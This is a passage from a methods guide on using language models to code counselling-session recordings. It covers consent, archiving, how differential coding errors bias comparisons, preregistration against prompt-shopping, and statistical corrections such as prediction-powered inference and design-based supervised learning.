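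Their guide is about text, where a researcher can often replace names and places with placeholders. A recording is harder to disguise, because the client's face and voice identify her and the model also needs them to code her behaviour. Blurring her face hides whether she has finished speaking or is only thinking, and altering the voices may make two speakers harder to tell apart. If the team disguises its recordings, it has to validate the model on the disguised versions.

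Clients who agreed to let a research team watch their sessions may not have agreed to share the recordings with a company. The consent form should state where the recordings will go. Before sending them, the team has to find out how long the company keeps the files, who can open them and whether the company may train models on them.

The audit set is useful only while the recordings exist, so a promise to destroy all recordings at the end of the study rules out any later test. The team could ask clients for separate permission to keep a few minutes in secure storage for longer. Clients who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the team should check that the audit set still includes both groups of counsellors and the kinds of speaker for whom the software is less accurate.

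### What to archive

Fang and colleagues recommend logging every request together with its settings and the model's output, because the final prompt alone is often not enough to reconstruct how the codes came about. Facchini could show that the prompts were identical a year apart only because the program had saved each one in full. For recorded behaviour, the archive should contain:

- the model's exact name, the version that the service reported with each response, any other identifier it returned, and the date and time;
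- every version of the prompt and codebook, with a note of which one produced the final codes;
- all settings, including those left at their defaults, and any rule for combining several runs;
- the files that the model received, such as audio clips, frames and transcripts, and the version of the software that made them;
- the model's complete responses, with refusals and malformed answers, as well as the codes extracted from them;
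- the audit set, with each coder's original answers, the settled codes and the codes from every model version;
- for a local model, the weights, the quantisation level and the software that ran it;
- the company's retirement notices and release notes as they stood at the time, since it can edit these pages later.

The team can publish the programs, the prompts and most of the settings. Fang and colleagues warn that logs may contain personal information and need checking or redacting before release. In the counselling study, a model's explanation of the code it assigned may include a client's words, so the full responses belong in restricted storage with the recordings.

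## Measuring and correcting the effect of coding errors on results

A model can pass a replacement test and still lead the counselling team to the wrong answer about the listening course, because a single agreement figure doesn't show which group of counsellors the errors affect.

### How coding errors change a comparison

Suppose counsellors who did not take the course (group A) interrupt in 20 per cent of segments, and those who took it (group B) interrupt in 10 per cent. The model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups. In group A, the missed interruptions and false marks each amount to 4 per cent of segments, so they cancel out and the measured rate is 20 per cent. In group B, the model correctly marks interruptions in 8 per cent of segments and falsely marks them in another 4.5 per cent, so the measured rate is 12.5 per cent. The course therefore appears to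 reduce interruptions by 7.5 percentage points instead of 10.

When sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.75 here. Such errors shrink differences and may hide small ones. They can't reverse the direction of a difference unless the model does worse than guessing.

*Differential error* is coding error whose rate differs between the groups or conditions that a study compares. Suppose the course teaches counsellors to murmur encouragement while the client talks, and the model mistakes some of the murmurs for interruptions. Its specificity in group B falls to 0.85. Correctly coded interruptions still make up 8 per cent of that group's segments, but false ones now make up 13.5 per cent, so the measured rate is 21.5 per cent. The course appears to make counsellors interrupt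 slightly more. With 10,000 segments in each group, this false result would be statistically significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.009). A speech recogniser that misses more words from some clients than from others could also cause differential error.

The model's overall kappa with the true codes would be 0.60 in that case, which might alert the team. But a higher kappa does not guarantee that the study will measure the effect of the course correctly. Suppose the model is right on 95 per cent of segments in each group, but all its errors in group A are missed interruptions and all its errors in group B are false marks. It would then mark interruptions in 15 per cent of segments in both groups, and the study would find no effect even though kappa would be 0.80.

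| | Group A, no course | Group B, course | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Same error rates in both groups | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| More false marks in group B | 20% | 21.5% | −1.5 points |
| 95% accuracy, opposite errors | 15% | 15% | 0 |

According to the summary by Camuffo and colleagues, the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan define the error as the model's code minus the correct one. Their general rule is that if this error is related to a variable in the analysis, such as the counsellor's group, the estimate is biased however small the average error is.

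A more accurate coder can bias a result more than a less accurate one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients, about half of whom took a new drug, and three coders who searched the patients' notes for a side effect. The drug's true effect on the side effect, as a logistic regression coefficient, was 1.0. A coder who got 15 per cent of the notes wrong at random produced an estimate of 0.62. The other two coders were both about 94 per cent accurate. One missed 25 per cent of the side effects among treated patients and 1 per cent among the rest, which lowered the estimate to 0.37. The other missed 3 per cent among treated patients and 30 per cent among the rest, which raised it to 1.43.

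### What happened to the results of real studies

In their comparison of input routes, Pipal and colleagues also checked how the models' codes affected two kinds of result. One was a regression relating the codes of 599 news videos to their view counts. With the human codes, videos about bad news and videos about conflict had more views. Six models and three input routes gave 18 estimates of each relationship, all smaller than the estimate from the human codes. On average, the coefficient was half as large for bad news and a fifth as large for conflict.

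Choosing the route with the highest macro-F1 hardly helped to recover the human-coded coefficients. That route gave the closest coefficient in 17 of 42 comparisons, and a random choice among the three routes would have done so in about 14. For three of the eight coefficients, more accurate codes tended to go with larger errors in the coefficient. The human-coded estimates were imprecise and the comparisons share the same videos and models, so the difference between 17 and 14 is not good evidence that macro-F1 is worthless for choosing a route, but a team should not rely on it.

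The other result was the share of videos that received each yes-or-no code. Even with the highest-scoring usable route for each model and code, 45 per cent of the models' estimates differed from the human-coded share by more than ten percentage points, and 21 per cent differed by more than twenty. Errors that mostly go in one direction, as the models' errors on bad news did, push the estimated share away from the human-coded one.

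Yang and Wang repeated the analyses of two published studies with codes from eight models. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in American primary schools. With trained raters' scores of the pupils' essays, the programme's effect was 0.44. With the eight models' scores, the effect was still positive but smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the raters' did not produce the estimate closest to theirs. The second study tested whether Russian state television mentions officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Crowd workers' codes indicated that it does, but codes from two of the models indicated the opposite. Pairs of coders disagreed on between 29 and 66 per cent of the news items, so the crowd workers' answer may not be the right one either.

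### How often model codes lead to a wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined the problem on a much larger scale. They took 37 text-coding tasks that already had human codes and formed 2,361 hypotheses about whether a code is more common in one group of texts than in another. One hypothesis was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Eighteen models then coded the texts, with five to seven prompts per task.

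The researchers tested every hypothesis with the human codes and again with each set of model codes. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it included a significant difference absent from the human codes, missed one that was present, or reversed its direction. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31 per cent for the best models and about 50 per cent for the smallest. Where the human codes showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's codes showed one in 26 per cent of cases. Where the human codes did show a difference, GPT-4o's codes missed it in 32 per cent of cases and reversed it in 4 per cent, a combined error rate of 36 per cent. The 31 per cent risk is the average of the 26 and 36 per cent rates. Even when the conclusion was right, the size of the difference was off by 41 per cent on average.

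High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. In one task, a configuration with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16 per cent of the time. Agreement among the human coders did not predict the risk, and models that passed the alt-test could still produce wrong conclusions. The most useful warning sign was a p-value close to 0.05 in the model-coded data, because wrong conclusions were most common near that threshold.

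The 31 per cent may not apply directly to a new study, for several reasons. The human-coded results were also estimates from samples, and a conclusion counted as wrong even if its p-value had only moved from 0.04 to 0.06. Baumann and colleagues report that their figures held up when they allowed for this uncertainty. About half of the hypotheses were based on the original data about the texts or their authors, and the rest split texts by criteria such as whether they contained a certain word. Newer models have since replaced all 18 in the study, which had to answer within 20 tokens and so had no room to reason first. The study also used only text.

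Later checks with newer models are much smaller, but they show that the problem persists. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.5-mini on three collections. One was a set of tweets by American legislators that human coders had marked as civil or uncivil. Based on the human codes, Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats after controlling for gender and chamber. All ten combinations of generative model and prompt gave the opposite result, and eight of the reversals were statistically significant. On the other two collections, which covered political threats in newspapers and attacks in campaign advertisements, the best models came close to the human-coded result and others overstated it.

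### Why prompts matter little on average and a great deal in one study

Baumann and colleagues found that prompt design accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in wrong conclusions that their statistical model explained. Yet a dishonest researcher could have chosen among the tested models and prompts to produce a false difference for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Such a researcher could also have hidden 98 per cent of the real differences and reversed 68 per cent of them.

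The first figure concerns averages. It compares prompts with examples to prompts without them, and detailed prompts to brief ones, over all tasks and hypotheses. Suppose one wording makes a model mark a few more texts by women, and another makes it mark a few more by men. Each wording creates a false difference in some studies and removes one in others, so on average neither is worse. In any particular study, though, a researcher can try both and keep the convenient one. (The statistical model also explained only 15 per cent of the variation, so most of what decides a single result was outside it.)

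The second figure reflects the large number of configurations available to choose from. If each of ten configurations has a 26 per cent chance of producing a false difference, and they err independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or 95 per cent. Real configurations share many errors, so more than ten are needed to reach that chance, but each task had at least 90. When the researchers allowed only the seven best models, they could still produce false differences for 70 per cent of the hypotheses.

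On the tweets, GPT-5.5-mini with examples in the prompt was the best of the ten combinations, and the same model without examples was the worst. Changing the prompt alone can therefore change a result considerably.

### Fixing the configuration in advance

A team can limit this freedom by *preregistering* its study, which means depositing a dated plan in a public archive before it sees the results. For the counselling study, the plan should state:

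- the hypothesis, and the exact figure that will test it, such as the difference in interruption rates between the groups;
- the model version, prompt, settings, input route and any voting rule;
- what happens to refusals and malformed answers, and how many of them would disqualify the model;
- how the team will draw its human-coded sample and correct the estimate;
- which other configurations it will run as a check, with a promise to report them all.

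Ordinary preregistration gives weaker protection here than in an experiment, where the data don't exist yet. The recordings and the model already exist, so a researcher could try fifty prompts in private and then preregister the one that gave the preferred result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent this. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, preregisters it along with rules for which future models are eligible, and runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. If models from four companies were eligible, the average wait would have been about two weeks between August 2025 and May 2026.

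They tested this idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in 100 peer reviews from 2020, which should have contained none. In the other, models read pairs of food diaries and judged whether people had eaten less on the second day, which was true for about half the pairs. The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models and looked for results at least three points too high. When a configuration gave such a result on one model, it did not give a false result on the next model in 74 per cent of cases for the reviews and 73 per cent for the diaries.

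The three-point threshold was low. With 100 pairs of diaries, a rate of 53 per cent is well within chance, and a significant result would have needed 59 per cent. For the diaries, 24 per cent of all valid runs crossed the threshold. Among configurations that had crossed it on one model, 27 per cent crossed it again on the next. A dishonest researcher would therefore have gained almost nothing by choosing a configuration that had crossed the threshold before, and the procedure is meant to prevent such a gain. But the 27 per cent also shows that the procedure does not prevent errors when the configuration is chosen honestly.

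The counselling team would have to run a replacement test on the new model before using it, and Thomas and colleagues allow such conditions if the plan states them in advance. A simpler safeguard is to keep the person who chooses the prompt and model from knowing which counsellors took the course. That person can still compare the model's codes with the reference codes but can't steer the result.

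### The basic correction

A preregistered model coder may still make more errors in one group than in the other. To remove the resulting bias, the team needs human codes for a random sample from each group.

It is risky to correct for coding errors only if a test shows that the error rates differ between groups, because a difference large enough to distort the results can be too small for the test to detect. Suppose the model wrongly marks an interruption in 5 per cent of group A's interruption-free segments and 8 per cent of group B's. That raises group B's measured interruption rate by 2.7 points more than group A's. A team with 300 human-coded segments from each group would usually find no significant difference between the error rates.

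The correction itself is simple:

corrected rate = the model's rate in all segments + the average of (human code − model code) in the random sample

*PERRY* (2025) gives this formula for averages of any kind, and a rate is an average when *yes* counts as 1 and *no* as 0. In group B, which has many false marks, the model's rate over 10,000 segments is 0.215. People code a random 300 of these segments, and their codes are on average 0.115 lower than the model's. The corrected rate is 0.215 − 0.115 = 0.10, which is the true rate. A real sample would give only approximately 0.10. In group A, the missed interruptions and false marks cancel out, so the correction is zero and the rate stays at 0.20. The corrected rates again give a reduction of 10 percentage points from the course.

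The human-coded segments must be a random sample with known selection probabilities. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that the correction fails if a researcher picks the most recent, easiest or most ambiguous cases. The segments used to write the prompt are also unsuitable.

Several methods build on this idea. One is prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which extends it to regression coefficients and other statistics. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is.

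*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues developed for social scientists, replaces each code with an adjusted one. In its simplest form, a segment that only the model has coded keeps the model's code. A segment that a person has also coded gets the model's code plus the human-minus-model difference, divided by the segment's probability of selection. If people code 3 per cent of the segments and the model has falsely marked one of them, that segment's adjusted code is 1 − 1/0.03, or about −32. This value is meaningless for a single minute, but the average over all segments equals the corrected rate, and the team can use the adjusted codes in an ordinary regression. The method also works when some segments had a higher chance of selection than others, so the team can keep its screening tool.

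Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan's framework leads to the same remedy in a different way. The researcher uses a validation sample to measure how the model's error is related to the variables in the analysis, then subtracts the resulting bias. In the example, group B's uncorrected interruption rate is 1.5 points higher than group A's. In the validation sample, the model overstates group B's rate by 11.5 points and does not overstate group A's. Subtracting 11.5 points from group B's rate puts it 10 points below group A's.

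### Giving the model's codes the right weight

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because it depends on only 300 human-coded segments. In group B, the human and model codes differ on 15.5 per cent of segments, and the standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.022. Using the 300 human codes alone would give a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300), or 0.017, so adding the model's codes makes the estimate less precise. In group A, where the model makes fewer errors and interruptions are more common, the correction helps. The standard error is 0.016, compared with 0.023 using the human codes alone.

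*PPI++* (2023) names this as a weakness of the original prediction-powered method and adds a weight, written λ, which determines how much the model's codes count:

corrected rate = λ × the model's rate + the average of (human code − λ × model code)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic correction, and setting λ = 0 uses the human codes alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human codes alone. The best λ is roughly the covariance of the human and model codes divided by the variance of the model codes. This gives 0.75 in group A and 0.35 in group B.

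| Standard error, in percentage points | Human codes alone | Basic correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Group B | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Difference between the groups | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

To reach a standard error of 2.2 points without the model, the team would need people to code about 540 segments in each group instead of 300. Saving about 240 segments of human coding per group is useful, but it is small relative to the 20,000 model codes. The team also has to estimate λ from the 300 human-coded segments, and with a very small sample the expected gain may not appear.

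These standard errors assume the segments are independent. If the sample contains several segments from each session, the team should resample whole sessions, as with agreement figures. To draw conclusions about the course in general, it should resample whole counsellors, because a course that worked for these counsellors may work less well for others.

### The cost in missed effects

Corrected estimates have wide intervals, so a study may fail to detect a real effect. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that is 2.8 times its standard error. With 300 human codes per group, that difference is about 8 points using human codes alone and 6 points using the tuned correction. If the course really reduced interruptions by 3 points, the team would probably miss it. Treating the model's 20,000 codes as correct would appear to lower the detectable difference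 to 1.6 points, but that figure ignores the coding errors that reversed the result in the example.

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining human and model codes, including design-based supervised learning and *confidence-driven inference*. In confidence-driven inference, people code more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, and the analysis corrects for this uneven sampling and adjusts the weight given to the model's codes. When the researchers only replaced some model codes with human ones, they still found a difference for 30 to 38 per cent of the hypotheses where none existed. Confidence-driven inference reduced this rate to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human codes, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, and in some cases the share missed rose by up to 60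 percentage points.

On average, using 1,000 human codes and no model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20 per cent. This can happen despite the guarantee for tuned corrections, because the guarantee requires a well-chosen weight, which a finite sample may not provide. The collections were also small, and the human sample could make up as much as 70 per cent of one, which left the model little to add. In the counselling study, by contrast, 600 human codes would cover 3 per cent of the segments.

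Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's results for the tweets, however, show that correction can reduce bias without making an estimate more precise. When they assumed that people had coded a tenth of the collection, design-based supervised learning brought every estimate close to the human-coded benchmark, including those that had pointed the wrong way. But the 95 per cent interval was 0.25 wide with the human codes alone, 0.30 with the best combination of model and prompt, and 0.46 with the worst. Combining the codes of three open models made the interval only about as narrow as it was with the human codes alone.

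The counselling team should therefore calculate the standard errors from a pilot sample before deciding how to use its coders' time. If the tuned correction is hardly better than human codes alone, a more accurate model or a clearer rule about murmurs may help more than another hundred human codes. If the team expects a small effect, it will need many more human codes with any method, because halving a standard error takes four times as many codes.

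A correction also does not replace preregistration. Each configuration gives a slightly different corrected estimate, and a researcher who tries enough of them can still report the most convenient one.

### When the human codes are open to dispute

All these corrections move the result towards what the human coders would have found if they had coded everything. If Anna and Ben wrongly count murmurs as interruptions, the corrected rate will include those murmurs too, and its confidence interval will be valid only for the rate that includes them.

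Nakamura and colleagues object more fundamentally that some cases have no single right code, so a correction has nothing to recover. They propose reporting a range instead, with every ambiguous case counted as "no" at the lower end and "yes" at the upper end. To estimate ambiguity, people judge whether the codebook settles each case in a random sample. Disagreement among several models serves as a rough indicator of ambiguity for the remaining cases, and the human judgements are used to correct that indicator in the same way as they correct a rate.

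Suppose 17 per cent of segments in group A clearly contain an interruption and another 6 per cent are ambiguous, while the figures for group B, the counsellors who took the course, are 8 and 4 per cent. The interruption rate is then between 17 and 23 per cent in group A and between 8 and 12 per cent in group B. Counsellors who took the course therefore interrupt less, by 5 to 15 percentage points, however the ambiguous segments are coded. If 15 per cent of the segments in each group were ambiguous, the ranges would overlap, and the team would have to improve its codebook before it could say whether the course had worked. The basic range assumes that the clear cases are coded correctly, so if the model makes errors on those, the results still need the correction.
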